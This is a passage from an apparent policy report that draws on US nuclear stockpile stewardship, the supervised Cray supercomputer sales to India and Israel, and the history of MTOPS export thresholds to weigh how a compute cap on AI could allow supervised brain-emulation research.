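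The scientists needed large computers because of the kind of fault they expected. Earlier weapons codes mostly modelled a warhead in one or two dimensions and assumed it was symmetrical in the others. But corrosion and cracks appear in particular places, so a model of an old warhead needs all three dimensions. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid produces eight times as many cells, and modellers usually have to halve the time step too, so the amount of computation grows sixteenfold. In 1996 the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, told Congress that the necessary calculations would take 100 years on existing machines. An early Livermore study concluded that sufficiently accurate simulations would need more than 100 trillion (10^14) FLOP/s.

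Livermore's fastest computer at the time ran at 13.7 billion FLOP/s, so the target was about 7,300 times higher. Reis and colleagues put the target at 10,000 times the speed of the fastest machines of the day and a million times that of machines in routine use for nuclear calculations. The first multiple looks too high, at least for the world as a whole. The fastest computer in January 1995, a Fujitsu machine in Japan, ran at 170 billion FLOP/s, and the target was about 600 times that. Even so, a ten-thousandfold increase in ten years would require the laboratories to double their computing speed every nine months, when the industry expected to double every eighteen.

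The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* describes the original target of 10^14 FLOP/s as enough for only an "initial capability" and gives the programme's next goal as 10^18, ten thousand times more. If Congress had written the original target into law as a ceiling on permitted simulation, the laboratories would have reached it in 2005.

### From ASCI Red to El Capitan

No company sold a computer close to what ASCI needed. Nine manufacturers presented plans at Santa Fe, and by the following March nearly all of them had closed, were in financial trouble or earned most of their money from other products. The government therefore had to pay for new designs as well as machines.

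In January 1995 Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, announced that the first machine would go to Sandia and consist of thousands of ordinary processors working in parallel. The initiative did not yet have a budget, so the department began with $15 million from a fund for transferring technology to industry. Intel's ASCI Red reached a trillion FLOP/s in December 1996, using 9,216 of the processors then found in the best desktop computers. Many computer scientists had doubted that anyone could program such a machine or keep it running, and had not expected any computer to reach that speed before 2000.

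| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Speed (FLOP/s) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996 | 10^12 | Desktop processors in parallel |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | 10^13 | IBM server processors |
| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 10^14 | More than 12,000 commercial processors |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 3.6 × 10^14 | 131,000 low-power processors |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 10^15 | First large machine with accelerator chips |
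| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 1.7 × 10^16 | About 1.6 million processor cores |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 9.5 × 10^16 | GPUs |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 1.7 × 10^18 | Chips that combine a GPU with an ordinary processor |

Reis and colleagues write that the programme met its milestones, which is slightly generous. Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review, gave 2004 as the deadline for 10^14 FLOP/s in *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998) and again in 2000, but the Purple supercomputer arrived in October 2005. El Capitan was also about a year late. These small delays hardly matter in a project that many experts had thought impossible.

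For a time, weapons scientists had far better computers than their civilian colleagues. HPCwire's *'ASCI' Turns 20* (2015) reprints a 1999 description of early ASCI machines as up to 20 times more powerful than those at the National Science Foundation's supercomputer centres. In the 1990s, American export rules restricted foreign sales of much slower computers. Since 2018, Livermore's main weapons machines have relied on GPUs, the type of chip that a compute cap on AI would restrict.

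ASCI Red cost roughly $50 million, ASCI White $110 million and El Capitan about $600 million. Congress gave the initiative $85 million in its first year, nearly twice what Clinton had requested, and $747 million in 2001. The initiative spent $5.2 billion over its first decade, more than four-fifths of it to support people doing research.

### Checking the codes against explosions

Adapting the software was also a large job. The laboratories' existing programs ran one step at a time, and programmers had to divide them among thousands of processors that constantly waited for each other's results. In 1999 ASCI was spending $100 million a year on this work, according to Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software* (1999).

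The scientists also had to change the programs themselves. Randy Christensen of Livermore recalled in 2004 that when an old simulation disagreed with an underground test, its users adjusted numerical "knobs" until the two matched. This worked while tests continued, but a code tuned this way gives little reason to trust its predictions for a weapon that has aged or has new parts. Faster computers alone would not have fixed this. The laboratories needed equations that described the physics correctly, and in 1996 Sandia's director told Congress that scientists still did not understand the physical principles behind some aspects of a nuclear explosion.

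ASCI's managers distinguished verification, in which programmers confirm that the code solves its equations correctly, from validation, in which scientists confirm that the equations describe the real world. A program that correctly solves the equations for a falling stone but uses the wrong strength of gravity passes verification and fails validation. The managers had underestimated this work, and in 1997 they created a separate part of the programme for it.

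In Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015), Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, described how scientists validate simulations of a nuclear explosion. They divide the explosion into its component processes, measure each one in an experiment and use the measurements to check the model of that process. Then they combine the models to simulate the whole explosion and compare the result with records of past tests.

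Different machines supply the measurements. The DARHT facility at Los Alamos X-rays a mock warhead core, made of a substitute for weapons plutonium, while high explosives crush it. The subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium. To study fusion and intense radiation, the laboratories use Livermore's National Ignition Facility, the giant laser whose legality the test ban negotiators had left to interpretation.

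Agreement with old tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scientists also used those tests to build the models. Correctly predicting something new would be stronger evidence, and the ignition facility provided a hard test of whether the codes could do so. When it was planned, the best codes indicated that its laser could ignite a fuel capsule. By 2016 it had not, although the laboratories' computers were by then about 200 times faster than the original target. Better instruments and three-dimensional simulations helped show why. Uneven laser light and tiny flaws in the capsule distorted the implosion much more than expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule, 110 nanometres thick, disturbed the implosion substantially. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022.

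Emulation researchers would depend on experiment in the same way, since they would have to check a fitted model against brain recordings they had not used to fit it. A law that let them run a large model but not fit one would leave them with a model they could not trust.

### The yearly assessment

Clinton's promise to withdraw from the test ban if a weapon's reliability came into doubt required a way to detect such problems. On the day he announced the safeguards, he also ordered a yearly assessment of the stockpile, which Congress made a legal requirement in 2002. The directors of the three laboratories judge the condition of the weapons, and the commander of US Strategic Command, whose forces would use them, gives a separate opinion. The secretaries of defence and energy then report to the president.

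The laboratories base their judgement on simulations, experiments and inspections of warheads from the stockpile. Los Alamos and Livermore, which have competed since 1952, review each other's work. Outsiders cannot properly review it because most of the evidence is secret.

If the secretaries could not certify a critical weapon, the president would have to consider whether to resume testing. The moratorium therefore comes up for review every year, but only on a narrow technical question. The stewardship programme is reviewed at the same time, because the assessors rely on its tools and can find where those tools fall short. The version the Senate considered in 1999 would also have required officials to give their reasons in writing and include any minority views.

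Reis and colleagues reported in 2016 that every assessment so far had ended with the two secretaries certifying the stockpile. The laboratory directors who assess the stockpile run institutions that depend on stewardship funding, so they have a reason to report that the program works. They also have some reason to find problems, because problems justify larger budgets. Moniz recalled that the directors "got a little bit wobbly" for a while in assuring Congress that the country could avoid tests, so they did not simply repeat what the White House wanted to hear.

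### What the programme found

The best-known discovery concerns plutonium. As the metal decays, it produces helium, which collects in bubbles. Many experts expected these bubbles to merge into larger voids, making the metal swell and weaken quite quickly. That would have been a serious problem, since the United States had closed its factory for plutonium cores, known as pits. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore examined metal from old weapons and made samples that aged faster by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium. The bubbles became more numerous but did not merge.

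In 2006 the two laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years. The JASON scientists reviewed the work and found credible minimum lifetimes of more than a century for most types of warhead. But ten years later, Reis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosives crush it.

Officials make broader claims. In 2015 Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for warheads, said that the laboratories now knew more about how the weapons work and age than they could have learned by exploding them. Outside reviewers have been more cautious but mostly favourable. JASON examined ASCI in 1996, when it had barely begun, and thought it was on a good path. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that the country had the technical means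 to maintain confidence in its existing weapons without periodic tests. A second Academies panel found in 2012 that those means were better than the first had expected. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel judged that stewardship had so far "succeeded in sustaining confidence" in the deterrent.

Nobody has exploded a refurbished warhead to test it, so all these reviewers assessed the reasons for believing that one would work. They also relied heavily on information from the laboratories. But they included scientists with no stake in the programme's budget, and their agreement over nearly two decades is better evidence than the laboratories' own praise.

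Stewardship did less for the factories, because the 1995 safeguards covered research and laboratories but not production. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service reported that work at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee depended on a steam system that had run continuously since 1954, and that ageing power lines threatened the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads. By then Congress had appropriated $68.9 billion for stewardship since 1996, slightly more than presidents had requested.

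### Simulation and new weapons

Some critics argued that the programme would defeat the purpose of the ban by letting the United States design new weapons without testing them. Bell told reporters in 1995 that the government did not intend to create new types of warhead, and that its offer to help France with simulation excluded them too.

Yet the capability was part of the programme from early on. A National Academies book gave ASCI's goal as simulating "the results of new weapons designs" as well as the effects of ageing. In 2005 Congress told the NNSA to investigate whether stewardship's tools could produce a new, highly reliable warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design one, but Congress did not authorise further development. In its account of the programme's first 25 years, the Department of Energy describes a coming transition to "fundamentally modified or new weapons" and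 expects the computing programme to contribute to options that "could be very different from those in the current stockpile".

Defenders of the arrangement reply that the American government always understood the treaty to permit design, so no one has broken a legal commitment. They also argue that a new warhead could make the moratorium easier to keep. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, argued in 2007 that the proposed replacement would reduce the likelihood of needing a test. Defenders add that the codes are most reliable for designs close to those the United States has already exploded. A really novel weapon would involve unfamiliar physics, where predictions could go badly wrong, as they had at the ignition facility.

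The last reply is the most convincing, but it becomes less so as the codes improve. Simulation could barely support maintenance in 1995, but 25 years later it was supporting plans for new weapons, although the ban's wording had not changed. Congress stopped the replacement warhead of the 2000s by refusing to fund it. Negotiators who wanted to permit simulation only for maintenance would have needed an end-use condition and a way for outsiders to check what the laboratories were modelling.

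### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a measure against proliferation and refused to take it up. Democrats pressed him through the summer of 1999, and on 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a debate and a vote. Committees held three days of hearings. When it became clear that the treaty would fall far short of the 67 votes it needed, many senators on both sides tried to postpone the vote. Several others refused, and on 13 October the treaty failed with 48 votes.

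The safeguards had won over some of the people they were meant to persuade. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package". The Senate adopted the safeguards unanimously as an amendment, and Helms said he had no problem with them. The treaty's opponents accepted these concessions but still voted against it.

They had a strong argument about timing. Brent Scowcroft and Henry Kissinger, both former national security advisers, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, wrote to senators that "the scientific case simply has not been made" for maintaining the weapons indefinitely without tests. They thought it was too early to judge whether stewardship could replace testing. They were right in October 1999, when ASCI Red, even after an upgrade, ran at about 3% of the speed targeted for 2005 and the ignition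 facility was still under construction. Reis and colleagues, who had good reason to defend the programme, concede that the scepticism was "arguably justified". Clinton was asking for a permanent commitment six years before his officials expected the substitute to be ready, and if it failed, he could offer only the right to withdraw.

Later results resolved much of this objection, but the United States still did not ratify the treaty. *Physics Today* judged in 2015 that it remained unlikely to get 67 votes. Concern about undetected foreign tests had always been separate from stewardship, and some senators now asked why the United States had ruled out new weapons when Russia and China were modernising theirs. President George W. Bush opposed ratification, kept the moratorium, and planned to shorten the two to three years needed to prepare a test. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification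 "immediately and aggressively" but never pressed for a vote, and the stewardship programme that Clinton had offered in return for a treaty continued without ratification.

### The dispute over resuming tests

At the end of October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had directed the "Department of War", his name for the Defense Department, "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department he named does not test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy tests them all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people feared a return to explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said within days that the tests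 under discussion were not nuclear explosions.

Experts who spoke to Losey (*Experts*, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up. The United States has the largest store of test data, so it probably has the least to learn from another explosion. India had long complained about this same advantage. The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) warned that Trump's statement had already increased concern about an arms race and the erosion of the norm against testing.

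In 2026, the argument turned to allegations that China has been testing in secret. On 30 September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, the kind of research Clinton's fourth safeguard called for (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with those allegations. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches distant instruments.

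A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. Depending on which sites are included and how much access is given, such visits could partly replace the treaty's inspections, which are not yet available.

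## Supercomputers sold for weather forecasting under supervision

In the 1980s the best computers for designing nuclear weapons were also the best for forecasting the weather. When India asked to buy one for forecasting, the United States agreed on condition that India use it only for approved work and accept safeguards. The sale is the closest precedent for letting researchers run a brain emulation, and nothing else, on a computer that an AI compute limit would otherwise forbid.

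### India's request

India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon, which waters its farms each summer but sometimes causes deadly floods. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower machines took more than 150, by which time more than six of the ten days had passed. President Ronald Reagan had promised in 1985 to sell India advanced technology, but many officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, would obtain it. They also suspected that India might use the computer for military work against Pakistan, an American ally.

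Negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative agreement in December 1986. The United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India had objected that this infringed its sovereignty. Observers widely believed that the Americans had dropped both demands, but the two governments kept the details secret.

India wanted the X-MP/24, a two-processor machine from the American company Cray Research. In October 1987 the United States approved a $20 million sale of the one-processor X-MP/14 instead. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that Cray had previously sold this model only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

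The substitution halved the number of processors but withheld no technology. In a written answer to the upper house of India's parliament, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (Rajya Sabha, 1987), the minister K. Natwar Singh said that the two models had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had been less satisfied a month earlier, when he wrote to Reagan that he hoped the computer would be "upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987).

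India signed purchase and maintenance contracts with Cray on 5 May 1988, as another minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988). The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in Delhi and was inaugurated on 25 March 1989, according to the centre. That was more than three years after the deadlock over safeguards began.

### The arrangement with Japan

American conditions would have had little effect if India could have bought an equivalent machine from Japan without them. India did show interest in a Japanese model during the deadlock. Japanese companies had learned to build supercomputers in the early 1980s. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, traces the joint US-Japanese policy to a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" of 1984, which covered exports to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada.

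The United States and Japan each ran their own system. A group of American agencies led by the Commerce Department negotiated with manufacturers under informal guidelines. Japan set up a similar system, but American manufacturers complained that it enforced the guidelines loosely and let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to American ones. In November 1986 the two countries agreed on ground rules for competing over the Indian sale. By the end of December, the United States was complaining that the Japanese had broken them.

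Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s, while supercomputers were large and rare and needed long-term support from their manufacturers. A buyer could hardly acquire one secretly or run it without the manufacturer's help. A GPU cluster big enough to emulate a human brain would also be hard to hide, but its owner could maintain it without the manufacturer's staff, so supervisors would have to come from somewhere else.

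### What a safeguard plan could require

A detailed official list of safeguards appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), a Commerce Department rule. American officials chose from the list for each licence. The buyer then signed a plan accepting the chosen conditions, and its government certified the plan. The rule dates from almost seven years after the Cray arrived in Delhi, so it is evidence of how American officials thought such a machine should be watched, but not of what India signed. The main controls were these:

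| Control | How it worked | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Resident vendor staff | The exporter's employees guided the buyer's security staff and did all maintenance | A buyer that ignored its own rules |
| Restricted accounts | Security staff opened accounts and issued passwords while the exporter's employees watched | People without permission |
| Usage logs | The computer recorded all use, and security staff checked the logs daily | Unusual or excessive use by people with permission |
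| Limits on remote access | Outside terminals and network links needed American approval | Users whom the security staff never saw |
| Inspection of programs | Security staff could read any program, stop it while it ran and examine its output | Forbidden work under an innocent label |

The computer's operating system sorted all work into two modes. In development mode, scientists could write and change programs once the security staff had confirmed the purpose. In production mode, a program could use the computer's full resources, but nobody could alter it. Before a program moved into production, the security staff and the exporter's employees had to certify that it served an approved purpose. The computer also recorded how each production job behaved, which would have helped supervisors notice if a job labelled as a forecast stopped behaving like one.

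These rules suit a weather centre, which runs much the same program every day on new observations. They would suit an emulation project less well, particularly while researchers were still fitting the model and changing its code. Certifying a program and then checking that nobody had edited it would also fail to distinguish AI training from an emulation that learned, because both can change billions of numbers in a model while the code stays the same.

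A licence could also cap monthly processor time. This mattered because forecasting might not keep a supercomputer busy all day. At the speed the *Monitor* reported, one ten-day forecast a day would have left nineteen hours for other work.

Outsiders also checked the supervisors. An independent consultant, approved by both governments but paid by the buyer, could audit the site every quarter. American officials or the exporter's staff could inspect it on short notice at least once a year, much like the surprise inspections India had resisted in 1986. If they found a violation, the United States could suspend the licence and withhold spare parts. The exporter's employees controlled the small stock of parts kept on site.

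Universities and other buyers that used a machine for many kinds of work had to set up a panel of experts to review each request to use it. Computers used only for business such as banking, insurance or travel reservations usually qualified for lighter conditions, according to the 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Control Policy*.

### Supervision in Delhi

The evidence on how the weather centre's Cray was actually supervised is thin and partly contradictory. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States sold it under strict conditions, kept it under "direct" American security until 1994 and blocked its use for space and nuclear research. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that American negotiators had dropped their demand for American operators. The terms may have become stricter before the final agreement, or Martin and Raghuram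 may have meant security provided by Cray's own employees. They do not mention logs, remote terminals or the inspection of programs.

The restriction on users had an effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites a May 1992 Indian newspaper report that the centre turned away scientists who asked to use the computer for "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Indian press complained of "American highhandedness", while Cray officials pointed to the episode as proof that the safeguards worked.

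This evidence shows only that the safeguards stopped people who openly asked to do forbidden work. A dishonest user would have asked for time to study the atmosphere. Weather forecasters and aircraft designers both calculate how air flows, so it could have taken an expert to tell their programs apart.

Neither Auerbach nor Martin and Raghuram report that anyone diverted the weather Cray to military use. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since either government might have kept such a discovery secret. The supervision was at least designed to detect misuse. By contrast, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that official visits to later buyers checked where a computer was but not how the buyers used it.

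The Cray may also have been less useful for nuclear weapons than American officials feared. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Until 1998, India also had only one test explosion to check a simulation against. A 1998 Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, concluded that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs an emerging nuclear state could produce. However, India's missile and aircraft engineers evidently wanted the Cray.

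### A shared computer for Israeli universities

The weather centre was easy to supervise because it had one main task. American officials faced a harder case when Cray applied to sell a supercomputer that Israeli university scientists would use over an open network. The Wisconsin Project campaigned for tighter controls, but its *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports arguments from both sides of the dispute.

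The Commerce and State departments supported the sale, while the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at first opposed it. One opponent said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray expected the wide access to be a safeguard, because nobody working on a secret weapon would want to reveal data and software on an open network.

The Department of Energy eventually accepted the Cray but opposed selling the universities smaller computers of their own. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be caught on a small machine. If that is right, emulation researchers should share one large, closely watched computer even if several smaller ones would be more convenient. But a shared machine deters misuse only if someone can recognise the misuse, and the official who opposed the sale doubted that anyone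 could.

### The price of supervision

The only official figures for the burden of supervision cover paperwork. The 1996 rule estimates five minutes for each usage or access log and half an hour for each monthly report. These figures leave out the security staff, the exporter's employees and the consultant's audits, which probably cost much more.

Delays in approval could cost the manufacturer even more. Around 1990, Cray built a second supercomputer for India, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Auerbach reports that the George H. W. Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to ensure that India would not use it to develop nuclear weapons or missiles. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then most institutions wanted something more powerful, and Cray could use the computer only to test replacement parts.

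The institute in Bangalore did research in many fields, so there was no single approved program to check everything the machine ran against. That may be why this sale proved harder to supervise than the first.

### India builds its own

India was already developing an alternative. The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, the year it signed the contract for the weather Cray. SPRAT's *PARAM* gives C-DAC's first budget as 300 million rupees for three years, while Auerbach puts it at $10 million, the price of the Bangalore Cray. C-DAC's engineers linked up to 256 small, easily available computers to work in parallel, and called the result Param.

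By March 1993 the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray. A Param cost $350,000, and the machine's 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, and a defence research group also built computers, because the United States would not let them use a Cray. India could run any program on these machines and sell them to any buyer.

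Cray's director of international trade affairs, Lisa Kjaer, complained that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own manufacturers. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, thought the policy had succeeded. In his view, India's ability to make a weaker machine itself was no reason to sell it a better one.

Later evidence partly supports Milhollin. GAO reported in 1998 that India's computers were believed to have limited capabilities. By then, engineers had tried the weather centre's forecasting program on three Indian machines. One of the engineers, Lokesh Bhasin, said that Param's results were inexact and its performance unstable, but he had since gone to work for Cray's parent company, and C-DAC's director disputed his account. The National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore reported more success. In Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*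 (1994), the head of its computing team said that its backup for the weather centre's Cray would match that machine's power for 5 million rupees instead of 200 million. But in 1996 even the Bhabha centre was planning to buy a Cray, because its own machines would need modification for some high-speed work.

Supervision cannot have started India's programme, because C-DAC was founded before the weather Cray arrived. Auerbach attributes the programme to India's frustration with licensing battles. But resentment of the conditions made it harder for Cray to win India back as a customer. Kjaer cited India's anger at giving up control over how it used the computer.

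American export rules could not stop India from building its own computer. A cap on AI computing would have to cover domestic machines as well as imported ones, so a laboratory that disliked the terms of an emulation licence could not lawfully avoid them by building its own machine. It could still press its government to leave the agreement.

### How the conditions ended

Martin and Raghuram do not explain why American security at the weather centre ended in 1994, but a change in US export rules may explain it. In the autumn of 1993 the United States had raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, the unit of computer performance in those rules. One X-MP processor peaked at only about 200 million FLOP/s, so the Delhi machine almost certainly no longer counted as a supercomputer. If so, supervision ended because computers in general had improved, without India having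 to show that it could be trusted.

The long list of safeguards remained in the regulations until April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the shorter standard plan that followed. That plan relied on the buyer's own security staff and did not require the exporter to station anyone at the site. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the rules in force in August 2026, still requires a signed safeguard plan with licence applications to export high-performance computers to certain countries.

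## Export thresholds that computers kept overtaking

The US conditions on the Delhi weather centre's Cray applied only while US rules classed it as a supercomputer. Until 1991, officials used a list of the ten or so fastest machines on sale, and added new models that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. Manufacturers complained that decisions made under unpublished terms were arbitrary, so the United States and Japan replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold. The United States kept raising the threshold as ordinary computers caught up with it. A compute cap that lets small machines run unsupervised would need a similar threshold.

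### What MTOPS measured

CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated exports to communist countries, adopted MTOPS as its measure of computer performance in 1990. Its members wanted a rating that depended only on a machine's hardware, so that nobody had to run a program to find it. An engineer began with the number of operations that each arithmetic unit could do per second, in millions, and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of binary digits in the numbers the unit handled:

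factor = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds of an operation. The fastest unit contributed its whole rate to the total, and each additional unit sharing the same memory contributed three-quarters of its rate.

Intel's 750 MHz Pentium III Xeon, a server chip, had two arithmetic units, each able to do two 32-bit operations per clock cycle. The first unit rated 750 × 2 × 2/3 = 1,000 MTOPS and each additional unit added 750, so the chip rated 1,750. A computer with eight of these chips had sixteen units and rated 1,000 + (15 × 750) = 12,250. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) gives the manufacturers' estimates as 1,750 and 12,251.

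The rating measured arithmetic and little else. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, lists what it left out, including memory size, the speed of the links between processors and the rate at which data moves in and out. The study cites a NASA test in which slightly over half of a set of benchmark programs were too big to run on any of the workstations tested, regardless of the machines' ratings. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 found that delivered machines' performance varied by a factor of two from what their ratings implied.

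GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) goes further and calls the measure heavily, "if not exclusively", dependent on a chip's clock rate. That is an exaggeration, because the measure also counts how many operations a chip does per clock cycle. In GAO's own 1999 figures, this gives a 400 MHz Motorola chip a rating of 2,469 MTOPS and a 733 MHz Intel chip only 1,710. The complaint about memory and links is sounder, and it applies equally to a cap written in FLOP/s.

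Goodman and colleagues thought MTOPS worked about as well as any single number could. It was meant to quickly identify sales that deserved a closer look, and no benchmark at the time accurately predicted performance across many kinds of machines and programs. MTOPS caused problems when officials also used it to decide which machines were dangerous.

### From 195 to 190,000

The US-Japanese agreement of 1991 defined a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. Within two years, desktop workstations fell under the supercomputer rules. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's new workstations exceeded it.

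The Clinton administration proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected. The two countries settled on 1,500, and the Commerce Department put that figure into its regulations in February 1994. Accounts of the controls often say incorrectly that the threshold rose to 2,000 in September 1993. The Delhi Cray was well below both figures.

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, in the first tier, needed no licence. Iran, Iraq, North Korea and four others, in the last, could buy almost nothing. China, India, Russia, Israel and Pakistan were among the 50 countries in the third tier, where military buyers needed a licence for machines above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers for machines above 7,000. From 1998 exporters also had to give the government ten days' notice before selling these countries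 a machine above a separate threshold, so that officials could demand a licence if they distrusted the buyer.

The table keeps these limits apart. From 1996 onwards it covers only the third tier.

| Announced | What the limit triggered | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Supercomputer rules | Named machines | 195 | 1992 |
| December 1993 | Supercomputer rules | 195 | 1,500 | February 1994 |
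| October 1995 | Licence, civilian buyers | 1,500 | 7,000 | January 1996 |
| October 1995 | Licence, military buyers | 1,500 | 2,000 | January 1996 |
| November 1997 | Advance notice | None | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | Licence, civilian buyers | 7,000 | 12,300 | July 1999 |
| July 1999 | Licence, military buyers, and advance notice | 2,000 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | Licence, civilian buyers | 12,300 | 20,000 | By August 2000 |
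| February 2000 | Advance notice | 6,500 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | Licence, all buyers | 20,000 for civilians | 28,000 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | Advance notice | 12,500 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | Licence, all buyers | 28,000 | 85,000 | 2001 |
| January 2002 | Licence, all buyers | 85,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

Each time the threshold rose, a large share of exports no longer needed individual review. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Over the same period, annual exports of machines above the lowest threshold then in force grew from 301 to 3,330, most of them to allies.

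### How long a limit lasts

The civilian limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS to 190,000 in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary computers improved at about the same pace. A personal computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II chip rated 408 MTOPS in 1998, and according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000. These figures imply a doubling every 15 to 19 months.

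From this pace one can work out how long any fixed limit will last. Suppose the limit is *m* times the performance of a mass-market computer, and that this performance doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the mass-market machine is 2^(*t/d*) times as fast as it was, and it reaches the limit when 2^(*t/d*) equals *m*. So

*t* = *d* × log₂(*m*)

With *d* at 15 months, a limit set at four times the performance of mass-market computers lasts 30 months. Doubling the limit adds only another 15 months, however high it already is. To last 30 years, a limit would have to start at almost 17 million times the performance of mass-market computers.

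The formula also applies to AI chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processors' peak speed triples every two years, which is again a doubling every 15 months. At that pace, a single chip would match the sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored in about five years. The drafters would then have to lower the limit to less than one chip, stop chips from improving, or require supervision for every buyer of a new chip.

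American officials left themselves far less headroom than a factor of four. They set each limit just above the rating of the next expected product, so the one after it was likely to exceed the limit. The July 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS came from a forecast that an eight-processor Intel machine rated at 12,251 would go on sale in mid-2000. In August 2000 officials expected a 26,000 MTOPS machine to be widely available early the next year, and chose a limit of 28,000. The January 2002 limit was reportedly based on Intel's Itanium chip, and a popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000.

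Despite the steady average, the increases were uneven. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose more than fifteenfold over the next two and a half. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every twelve months because, in their experience, officials put reviews off until industry pressure became contentious.

In 1997, after American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without licences, Congress passed a law that added another delay. A higher threshold for advance notice could take effect only 180 days after the president justified it in a report. If computer speed doubles every 15 months, it rises by about 32% in 180 days. Mass-market computers would overtake a limit set at four times their speed in 30 months, and a fifth of that time would pass before the limit took effect. A limit set less than 32% above mass-market speed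 would already be out of date when it took effect.

Three times in a row, the US government had announced a higher export threshold within three weeks of a new notice level taking effect. On 1 February 2000, as the notice level of 6,500 MTOPS came into force, the Clinton administration announced an increase to 12,500. That level took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the administration announced an increase to 28,000. By the time the 28,000 level took effect in February 2001, the limit for licences was already 85,000.

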